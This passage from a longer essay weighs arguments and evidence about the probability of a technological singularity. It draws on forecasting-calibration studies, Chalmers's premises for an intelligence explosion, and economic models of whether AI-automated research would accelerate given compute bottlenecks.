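A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, which explains the model, called the model useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" whose chance of success could be used to estimate the chances of later ones. Davidson accepts that research isn't a series of separate attempts. He uses the trials to spread probability over the total effort that AGI might require, and argues that a different method with similar assumptions would give similar answers. This defence seems fair, but it means the numbers come mostly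 from his judgement about X.

The starting date matters less than you might expect. If people have been working on AI since Aristotle, about 2,300 years ago, Laplace's original rule gives a probability of only 0.7 percent for the next sixteen years, but still 4 percent for the next century.

This method ignores what researchers have achieved along the way, so someone who used only this method would treat a year in which AI learned to write most of a laboratory's code the same as a year in which it learned nothing. It also can't improve an estimate for step B. That step has had no trials yet, so the method just returns the probability you started with.

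### How far ahead we can see

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a different reason for starting low in *The Singularity Is Far*, a 2008 blog post about Kurzweil's book. He accepted that a singularity is compatible with the known laws of physics and might happen if people survive for long enough. But he thought the "argument from absence of counterarguments" gets weaker the further ahead we look, because people working toward a distant goal may discover an unexpected reason why it was the wrong goal. He said the same about quantum computers, his own subject, and had never assumed that anyone could build them.

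If researchers have a 5 percent chance in each decade of running into an obstacle nobody has thought of, a plan that takes two decades has about a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. That chance falls to about 60 percent for a plan that takes a century and about 21 percent for one that takes three centuries. Unforeseen obstacles are therefore a good reason to distrust very high estimates for distant events. They can't justify a very low estimate on their own, because even over three centuries they only reduce the original probability to about a fifth of its value.

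Aaronson's own estimate was much lower. He wrote that, if forced to guess, he would say human-level AI was many centuries or even millennia away, though he allowed for surprises. He based this partly on his experience of AI research and partly on what he had learned from theoretical computer science, where people can state a problem perfectly and still have no idea how far they are from solving it.

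Yudkowsky objected in the comments that this habit supports uncertainty, not a long delay. We can be confident that there is no shortcut to making a star out of hydrogen because we know what it takes, but nobody could rule out a shortcut to an intelligent machine because nobody knew what making one took. He wrote that flight and atomic energy looked fifty years away or impossible a century before they arrived, and still did five years before. Another reader, Michael Vassar, could think of essentially no goal that people had reached after millennia of steady progress.

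Both objections seem right, and events since 2008 support them. Aaronson's general point is also somewhat weaker now for step A, because today's AI is much closer to human ability than anything he had seen, which leaves less room for an unknown obstacle. It still applies to machines far beyond human ability. He found it hardest to accept that such machines would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. Above a certain threshold, any computer can simulate any other, only more slowly, so he expected at most minds whose history we could follow "in extreme slow motion". Even so, a mind that thinks ten thousand times faster than ours might be enough for step B.

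### The charge of blind faith

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2012), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, set a much higher standard. Fideism is belief that rests on faith instead of evidence. They compare the singularity with the miracles of Christianity, because both are momentous events that nobody today can observe and that lie far from the present. In their view there are three positions on when to believe in such an event:

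- Rationalism requires a valid deductive argument whose premises are each at least probable.
- Empiricism requires direct perception of the event or being in question, to which one may add valid deductions.
- Fideism allows belief with little or no evidence.

They rate the premises on a scale devised by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A claim can be evenly balanced, probable, beyond reasonable doubt, evident or certain, and there are matching grades of improbability below evenly balanced. They themselves hold the strictest form of rationalism, which demands a proof from premises that are certain.

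They then consider Chalmers's argument, developed from Good, that there will be human-level AI, that it will lead to AI above human level, and that this will lead to AI far above human level. The argument is valid, but its premises are not certain. Human minds might process information in ways that no ordinary computer can. The state of AI in 2012 did not make the premises evident either, since a clever toddler could converse better than any machine and no program could do the exercises in an introductory programming class. They also reject the weaker claim that the premises are probable, partly because supporters never explain what superhuman intelligence would consist of. They conclude that believers in the singularity are fideists, but add that the singularity may happen anyway.

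Proof from certain premises is far too strict a standard for forecasts. Nobody can prove in this way that France will hold an election in the 2030s. In a commentary on the chapter by Bringsjord and colleagues, Vinge wrote that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics, and that planners have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He also gave an example of superhuman intelligence, a machine that can pass for a human in conversation and runs at a much higher speed.

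The weakest form of their rationalism has the opposite problem. If each of the three premises is 60 percent likely, given the ones before it, each is probable, but the chance that all three are true is only about 22 percent. Someone could therefore meet the standard and believe in a singularity that probably won't happen by that route.

More importantly, the standard is about belief, and a person who gives the singularity a probability of 10 percent doesn't believe in it, and would put it well below the middle of Chisholm's scale. Even someone at 50 percent has no belief either way. So the charge of fideism could apply only to people who think a singularity is more likely than not, and most of Nielsen's range is below 50 percent. If no machine could follow a conversation or write a simple program, that would be a reason to choose a low number, but machines have learned to do both since 2012.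 Anyone who lowered their estimate because machines couldn't do these things should raise it now that they can.

People can also take it on faith that machines will never do something. *Singularitarians, atheists, and why the problem with artificial intelligence is H.A.L* (Floridi, 2015) criticises two "churches", one that believes in the singularity and one that believes computers "cannot do x".

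### Who has to prove what

Luke Muehlhauser wrote the guest post *What Should Skeptics Believe about the Singularity?* for sceptics when he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. He set out the claims that people connect with the word "singularity", with references for each, and left sceptics to examine them with their usual methods and draw their own conclusions.

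This is better than accepting or rejecting the singularity as a package. Kurzweil's version includes eternal life and uploading people's minds to computers, and a sceptic who finds both incredible has still learned nothing about whether machines will outdo people at engineering. Much of what makes the singularity sound extraordinary is not part of steps A, B and C. Separating the claims doesn't give you a probability for each one, but it does keep your doubts about the least plausible claims from lowering your estimates for the others.

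Fisher and Severini still think the burden of proof is on those who expect a transformation. They write that such people have to argue that intelligence need not be biological, that long-run patterns in history will continue, and that technology will go on growing exponentially. Anyone who calls the transformation inevitable has to be completely sure of all three. That is a fair demand on people who say the singularity will happen, but much less fair on someone who gives it a 10 percent chance, because they can seriously doubt all three. Requiring exponential growth in technology generally also seems too strong, since AI could improve quickly while transport and housing hardly changed.

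When the evidence in a criminal trial is inconclusive, the burden of proof requires the court to acquit, because we have decided that it is worse to convict the innocent than to acquit the guilty. A credence has no such default, not even zero or 50 percent, so Nielsen's sceptic needs reasons as much as his enthusiast does. Karnofsky adds that some people may live in the most important century, so we should be wary of any rule that would reliably lead them to deny it.

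Each side has to justify the distance between its number and a defensible starting point. Multiplying Davidson's best guess of 20 percent for step A by 2100 by the 0.4 and 0.5 from the earlier example for the other two steps gives 4 percent, or odds of 1 to 24. From there, an enthusiast needs evidence with a Bayes factor of 24 to reach 50 percent, while a sceptic needs a factor of more than 400 in the other direction to reach 0.01 percent. Using Nielsen's lowest figures for B and C instead gives a starting point of 0.4 percent. The enthusiast then needs stronger evidence than the sceptic, with a factor of about 250 to reach 50 percent compared with about 40 to reach 0.01 percent.

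## How often confident forecasts have been wrong

An argument has to be very strong to justify a factor of several hundred. Feeling sure is some evidence that a person is right, and psychologists have spent decades measuring how much. In the 1960 spelling experiment by P. A. and J. K. Adams that Nielsen cited, people who felt certain were right only about 80 percent of the time.

People can also be too cautious. In an earlier experiment, J. K. Adams flashed each of forty words ten times in a row, a little more brightly each time, and people wrote down what they thought they saw and how sure they were. They were right far more often than they expected. *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), suggests that people may have reported low confidence because they knew the same word would appear again. In most of the tasks it reviews, however, people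 overestimated how much they knew.

### Million-to-one odds

In 1977 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein investigated people who were virtually certain of their answers. Such experiments typically use general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. Scott Alexander gives rough results in *On Overconfidence*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex:

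| Claimed chance of being wrong | Actual share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 20% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 15% |
| 1 in a million | about 5% |

From the top row to the bottom row, the claimed chance of error falls by a factor of ten thousand, but the actual error rate falls only by a factor of four. The people in the bottom row knew more than those in the top row, so their confidence was somewhat informative, but they were wrong fifty thousand times as often as they claimed.

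People are also overconfident when they estimate quantities. If you give a range that you are 98 percent sure contains the right number, the number should fall outside it 2 percent of the time. In the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, it fell outside the range in 20 to 50 percent of cases.

Alexander applied these results to people who put the chance of human-level AI this century at one in a million or less. Someone calibrated at that level could make a million similar predictions and get only about one wrong. At 25 to a page, a million predictions about what science and technology will or won't do in the next hundred years would fill 27 books as long as *War and Peace*. He also imagined a bet on each prediction made with this much confidence, in which you win a dollar if it is right and lose a million dollars if it is wrong. Few people would take that bet on the future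 of AI, though most would take it on the sun rising tomorrow.

### Whether trivia is a fair test

A sceptic who has thought about AI for years may object, with some justification, that a considered judgement is nothing like a guess about absinthe. Part of the justification is that results depend on how experimenters choose their questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that a short list may contain too many questions that mislead people, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Koriat (2018) tested the effect of such choices in 16 experiments and found that more confident answers were more likely to be correct on questions that most people got right, but less likely to be correct on questions that most people got wrong. A representative sample of questions tends to favour the correct answer, he argues, because people are adapted to the world they live in. Misleading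 questions therefore make people look worse than they are in ordinary life. However, nobody can tell in advance whether a question about the next century is one that misleads most people.

Overconfidence is mainly a problem with hard questions, and the future of AI is one of them. In a 1962 study by Stuart Oskamp, psychology students, trainees and experienced clinical psychologists used personality test results to judge whether men had entered hospital for psychiatric or medical reasons. All three groups were overconfident overall. In their first session, for example, the students were right 70 percent of the time, but their average confidence was 78 percent. On the easy cases, all three groups were slightly underconfident.

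People can also be overconfident about subjects they care about. Alexander looked at a survey of about 1,400 readers of Less Wrong, a website devoted to clear thinking. About 80 were at least 99.9 percent sure that there are intelligent aliens elsewhere in our galaxy, and about 170 were at least 99.9 percent sure that there are none. We don't know which group is right, but at least about 80 of these 250 people are wrong. That is about 32 percent, while they had allowed for at most 0.1 percent.

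Confident forecasts based on mathematical models can also be wrong. Alexander describes a group of investment bankers who used a model to calculate that their trading strategy had a 1 in 10^135 chance of missing its targets in any given year. The financial crisis began the next year, and the strategy missed its targets.

The best evidence for the sceptic's reply comes from people who forecast often and learn how accurate they were. In 1967 and 1968, the United States Weather Bureau compared tens of thousands of its rain forecasts with the weather that followed. The stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of only 3 percentage points for the period immediately after each forecast, and by 5 points for the most distant period.

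Political forecasters can do nearly as well. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years. On average, these people were overconfident by 3 percent. An hour of training halved overconfidence for the following year, and training and teamwork together reduced it to 1 percent. The remaining overconfidence was mostly in the most confident forecasts.

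Considered judgements can therefore be much better than answers to trivia questions. But these forecasters were predicting near-term events and could learn from their mistakes. Someone who predicts what AI will do by 2126 can't learn this way, because they will never find out whether they were right.

### Events that experts called impossible

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested forecasts over longer periods, in a project that ran for almost twenty years. As Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock gave experts three possible outcomes for a political or economic event, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and asked them to rate how likely each was from 0 to 10. The experts typically had a doctorate and about twelve years of experience. According to a review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting*, 284 experts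 made 82,361 predictions. Events they gave little or no chance happened about 15 percent of the time, and events they called sure things failed to happen about 27 percent of the time.

The scale was too coarse to test claims like "one in a million". An expert who used whole numbers might have given a 0 to anything they thought less than 5 percent likely, but 15 percent is still three times that.

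The experts in this study did only slightly better than someone who gives each outcome the same chance, and no better in their own fields than outside them. But they did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, so the study doesn't prove that experts know nothing, though people often cite it as if it did. *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper that used the project's data, argues that reviewers who wanted to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts did.

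Tetlock also compared "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, with "foxes", who know many small things and distrust grand theories. The foxes were better forecasters, partly because they changed their minds more. When an event surprised them, foxes revised their estimates about 59 percent as far as Bayes' rule required, compared with 19 percent for hedgehogs. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident in the view that had just failed.

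### AI forecasts that were too low

The most useful test of singularity forecasts is how well people have forecast AI itself. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) answered questions about threats to humanity. The outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions are now known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts.

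One question asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Three other questions were about standard tests for language models, and the models scored much higher than most participants expected. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
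|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Neither group considered any of the four outcomes more likely than not.

A newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys AI researchers, economists, industry staff and policy experts every month. In 2025 it asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 as the most important in mathematics, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert said 60 percent, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). A quarter said more than 81 percent, and another quarter said less than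 30.

If the chance of a solution is the same every year, a 60 percent chance over fifteen years works out to about 6 percent a year, and a 30 percent chance to about 2.4 percent. On that assumption, most of these experts put the chance of a solution in any single year below 10 percent.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a task AI would be able to handle by the end of the year. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this by timing human experts on software tasks and finding the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey began on April 20. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. On May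 8, while the survey was open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In eighteen days, the best result had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months.

The median expert also expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80 percent of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. AI systems now often finish day-long software tasks. They may not yet do so 80 percent of the time, but 2030 now looks too late.

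### Forecasts that were too high

People have also long overestimated how fast AI would progress. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess victory took almost forty years and the mathematics took longer. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and sixty-one years later they still can't. Being 95 percent sure of that in 1965 would have been as overconfident as being 95 percent sure that machines would never play good chess.

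Kurzweil has a mixed record. In 1990 he expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by about the end of the century, which happened in 1997. But in 1999 he predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to computers, and most people still type. The technology did arrive, but later than he expected. A forecast of step A could also be decades too early without step A being any less likely within a century.

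Some of the 2022 tournament's forecasts outside AI were also wrong. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much.

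The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI results alone therefore don't show that more optimistic forecasters are usually more accurate. Across all the short-run questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Lists of foolish predictions can also mislead. Alexander mentions the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear power as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce it. He also mentions Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, two years before he and his brother did. These examples show that even the best specialists can be wrong about their own subject, but not how often, because people tend to forget correct doubts, such as those of the engineers who didn't believe we would all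 drive nuclear-powered cars.

### What a surprise at 2.3 percent proves

If well-calibrated forecasters give many events a probability of 2.3 percent, about one in 43 of those events should happen. If each of the tournament's 38 resolved questions had included one such event, and the events were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 59 percent. The Olympiad result alone is therefore weak evidence that the superforecasters were badly calibrated, especially as people were bound to pick out the most surprising result afterwards.

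It is harder to blame bad luck for all four AI outcomes. If they had been unrelated, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' numbers and about 1 in 500 based on the experts'. But the outcomes were closely related, since faster progress in language models helps with all four tests. If they always occurred together, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, which was 2.3 percent for the superforecasters and 8.6 percent for the experts. The Bayes factor in favour of the experts' view of AI is therefore probably between about 4, the value if the outcomes always occurred together, and about 65, the value if they were unrelated.

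Even a factor of 4 should change some minds. Suppose that in 2022 you gave the experts' view of AI progress a 10 percent chance of being right and the superforecasters' view 90 percent. A factor of 4 should raise the 10 percent to about 31 percent. A fox who moved only 59 percent of the way would end up at about 22 percent, and a hedgehog who moved 19 percent of the way at about 14 percent. After a few surprises of this size, two people who started with the same opinion and saw the same news can disagree widely.

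But this evidence concerns how quickly AI improves at tasks people set for it, so it bears much more directly on step A than on whether an intelligence explosion would follow.

### Why short-run accuracy says little about the long run

The tournament's organisers hoped to find out whose long-run forecasts to trust by checking who had done well on the short-run questions. But forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of each risk by 2100.

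One likely reason is that the participants' scores were too similar for a comparison to show much. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. All of them did far better than a sample of the educated public.

The questions were also a poor test of insight. Many asked about rare events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, each did at least as well as the typical individual forecaster. Someone could follow either rule without any view on whether machines could redesign themselves. Being right about AI benchmarks also doesn't settle how dangerous AI is, since a person can expect machines to be both very capable and safe.

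Neither the superforecasters' general record nor their mistakes about AI are a good reason to adopt an extreme estimate, whether their own low estimates of long-run risk or the highest ones. Anyone who cites those mistakes as evidence for a singularity has to explain how faster progress on benchmarks makes the later steps more likely.

### How much a conviction is worth

We can use Tetlock's results to estimate how far an expert's conviction should move a probability. Each forecast covered three possible outcomes, exactly one of which happened, so the average outcome had a one in three chance, or odds of 1 to 2. When the experts gave an outcome little or no chance, it happened 15 percent of the time, which is odds of 15 to 85, or about 2.8 times lower than average. When they called an outcome a sure thing, it happened 73 percent of the time, which is odds about 5.4 times higher than average.

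The earlier example started with a 4 percent probability of a singularity, or odds of 1 to 24. If an expert as reliable as those Tetlock studied is convinced that it won't happen, the probability falls to about 1.4 percent, and if the expert is convinced that it will, the probability rises to about 18 percent. Both shifts are probably too large, because the expert's conviction may rest on the same evidence as the 4 percent, and we shouldn't count that evidence twice.

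People who claimed million-to-one odds on trivia questions did better. They were right about 19 times out of 20 where a guess would have been right half the time, so knowing they were this confident raises the odds that an answer is right by a factor of 19. A conviction that reliable would lower 4 percent to about 0.2 percent, which is also Nielsen's floor. Lowering 4 percent to one in a million would take a factor of about 42,000, more than two thousand times the factor for the trivia questions.

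## Whether human-level AI would lead to rapidly improving AI

Step B, that human-level AI would lead to rapidly improving AI, is the most disputed of Nielsen's three steps. Forecasters have underestimated how fast people would improve AI, but that doesn't show what would happen once machines did the research themselves. Nielsen thought a reasonable person could give this step a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 once human-level AI exists, and that anyone who goes lower needs a deep insight into why machines couldn't keep improving themselves. The main candidates are that good ideas get harder to find and that research needs computing power as well as intelligence.

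### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers turned Good's idea into an argument that a sceptic can attack one premise at a time. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the cleverest person by as much as that person exceeds a mouse. His premises are:

1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
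3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing, such as a nuclear war, a ban on AI research or a lack of interest, stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, though Chalmers thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. He gave no probability for the intelligence explosion, but wrote that people should take it very seriously.

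Whether AI leads to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods are hard to extend. Getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent, and a more accurate computer copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain. But software can almost always be improved, and engineers can give a learning system a better algorithm or more to learn from. Today's AI comes from machine learning, so a sceptic who rejects this step has to argue that human intelligence happens to be at or near the limit of what anyone can build, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

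Getting from AI+ to AI++ requires many successive improvements of the same kind, so it needs a stronger assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Under this thesis, if a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its predecessor, the machines it can design will be 10 percent more intelligent too. With gains of 10 percent per generation, the forty-ninth generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, the machines never become more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the starting point.

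People who doubt that "a hundred times as intelligent" means anything can apply the argument to a specific skill, such as programming, instead of intelligence. If machines can write programs that are better programmers than they are, and those programs can do the same, programming ability will explode. Whether the ability to do science or win wars would rise with it is a separate question.

Chalmers offered little evidence for proportionality. He suggested that a 10 percent gain might lead to breakthroughs that bring much larger gains, and gave the example of Alan Turing, whose modest advantage in design ability over an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still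 available, so it can't show that returns stay high after many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied Good's argument. If we could train a "superteacher" who was better than anyone at every kind of teaching, they could train an even better teacher, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers answered that pupils' brains may limit what any teacher can achieve, and that designing AI might not have such a limit. This seems right, but it means Good's argument depends on facts about AI research as well as its logic. Chalmers agreed that the prospects for a singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper had concentrated on it.

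### The growth equation

Economists and AI researchers often model the feedback loop with one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the capability of AI, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k sets the pace at the start. The exponent r measures how much a more capable AI speeds up further progress. Suppose that A starts at 1 and is initially growing at a rate of 100 percent a year. The time it takes to grow a thousandfold depends enormously on r:

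| r | Type of growth | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 999 years |
| 0.5 | Faster than linear, slower than exponential | about 61 years |
| 1 | Exponential | about 6.9 years |
| 1.5 | Infinite after 2 years | about 1.94 years |

If r is below 1, capability keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. By the time capability has quadrupled, the rate has dropped to 50 percent a year if r is 0.5, or risen to 200 percent if r is 1.5.

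Ord explains where r comes from, using a model by the economist Charles Jones. In this model, technical progress depends on the number of researchers, L, and on how much they have already discovered:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is positive because ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls as A rises.

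This changes if AI does the research. Let A be the efficiency of the software and C the available computing power. The workforce is then C multiplied by A, because software that is twice as efficient lets you run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

so r is 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means that the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the growth rate rises by about 15 percent each time efficiency doubles. If β is 0.8, it falls by about 13 percent.

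Ord points out that this is a model of growing efficiency, in which the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He considers it a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### Estimates of the return to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to find out which side of the line AI research is on in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might change as AI becomes very capable. They consider a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI can do all AI research and improves its own software while the amount of hardware stays the same.

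They illustrate the loop with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough to run two researchers on the same hardware. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it takes a month and a half. If each doubling then keeps requiring 1.5 times as many papers as the last, each will take three quarters as long as the one before, and efficiency will become infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

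Their measure is the number of times software improves twofold when the total amount of research ever done doubles. This return is not the same number as Ord's r, but both mark the border between slowing and accelerating growth at 1. The first five estimates here come from the research group Epoch AI:

| Field | Return |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
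| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these fields, but its return could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. They think the figures capture progress in achieving existing abilities with less compute, but leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training. Each of these could double the return, so their best guess for AI software is between about 1 and 4.

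If the return is 3 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and 4.8 days. Software would be a thousand times better in under three months if nothing slowed it down. If the return is 0.7 and the first doubling also takes a month, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last. Software would still get about thirty times better in the first year, which Eth and Davidson think is roughly comparable to the current yearly improvement from software and hardware together.

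They expect a sudden speed-up even before the loop has time to work. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that trained the first AI able to do all AI research might be able to run millions of copies of it. They guess that this could shorten the time software efficiency takes to double from about six months to one or two. The speed-up would be smaller if each copy needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, until the software became more efficient.

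In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and a co-author estimate about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. Ten years of progress beyond human-level AI would very likely count as step B, but three might not, depending on what "far more intelligent" means.

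These returns are based on human researchers, and the one for image recognition is close enough to 1 that a modest error could mean progress would slow down rather than accelerate. The researchers also had more and more computing power, and perhaps that, rather than the additional researchers, produced much of the improvement.

### Whether computing power would block the loop

According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), this objection rests on the idea that AI research needs both cognitive labour and computing power. Researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they have trained a model to test it. A million brilliant AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. As the easy ideas ran out, they would need more experiments for each new discovery, and progress would slow.

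Davidson discusses a more exact version in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It uses an equation that economists apply to labour and capital:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of progress, K is computing power, L is research labour, and α is the weight of computing power, which Davidson sets at one half. The number ρ shows how easily labour can replace computing power. If ρ is negative, progress has a maximum speed that no amount of labour can exceed. With K fixed at 1, these are the speeds compared with today's:

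| ρ | With 1,000 times the labour | With 100,000 times the labour | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 32 | 316 | none |

Epoch AI pointed to an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research is similar, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress less than sixfold, and progress would soon slow again as new ideas became harder to find.

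Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide to AI research. The economic estimates come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while in AI research it would change by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Factories can reorganise over time to make better use of plentiful labour, which may explain why long-run estimates of ρ are closer to 0. AI researchers that think very fast might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

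Davidson also argues that the bottleneck is the number of experiments, which can grow even if the number of chips doesn't. When training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of the same quality. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative, and that better software doesn't allow more of those. But Davidson points out that the number of such experiments the world's chips can run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. If these experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, but it didn't.

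This reply is good, but it doesn't show that progress could continue with no new chips. Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, the shortage of computing power would matter little at first but could matter a great deal later. He tentatively gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could multiply "effective training compute" by at least 100,000 within a year. Effective training compute is the amount of computing power the old software would have needed to get the same result.

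Even the lower end of his estimate doesn't support a p(B|A) below 0.1, because step B is much easier to satisfy, since it allows for new chips and can take longer than a year. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out that both sides expect at least some acceleration. If you give step B a 5 percent chance if computing power blocks the software loop and a 50 percent chance if it doesn't, you need to be about 89 percent sure of the blockage to get below 0.1. Estimates from factories can't justify that much confidence.

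### Ord's result about generations

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but an AI has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite.

In the earlier example, computers double in speed after two years, then one year, then half a year. The pattern comes from a loop that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Each doubling makes the AI engineers twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which never exceeds four. After ten doublings, computers are 1,024 times faster, about a day and a half of the four years remains, and the next doubling takes about 17 hours.

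Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, because it takes that long to manufacture the new chips. The doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and then a month each. Speed never becomes infinite, but by the end of the fifth year computers are still about 260,000 times faster than at the start. This is why objections to infinite growth don't refute step B. (Real chip factories take far longer than a month to change over to a new design, so the example is much too fast for hardware.)

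Ord proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date only if two conditions are met. The generation times must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, and the gains must add up to infinity. Generation times of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum is infinite. Larger gains can't compensate for generation times that shrink too slowly. For example, if each generation takes exactly a year and adds the square of the current capability, capability starting at 1 grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million in the fifth year, but it is finite every year. Under the continuous equation with r equal to 2, it would become infinite after one year.

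Once you allow for generations, any loop whose gains rise more than in proportion to capability will by default grow faster than exponentially without ever becoming infinite. Ord doesn't claim that AI research will be such a loop. He thinks growth would probably accelerate while machines took over from people, settle into a very fast exponential once the generation time could shrink no further, and finally level off. He also notes that making research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, would produce a decade's worth of progress each year.

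Other parts of his analysis support the sceptic. Replacing today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades, and improving a model's main training takes months. AI can improve the software around a model in seconds, but this would probably bring only limited gains if the model itself stayed the same. Progress could also stall in subjects where a computer can't check the answers automatically. Returns can rise or fall later, so measurements of current progress can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. This limits what the estimates for image recognition can show about whether the loop will take off.

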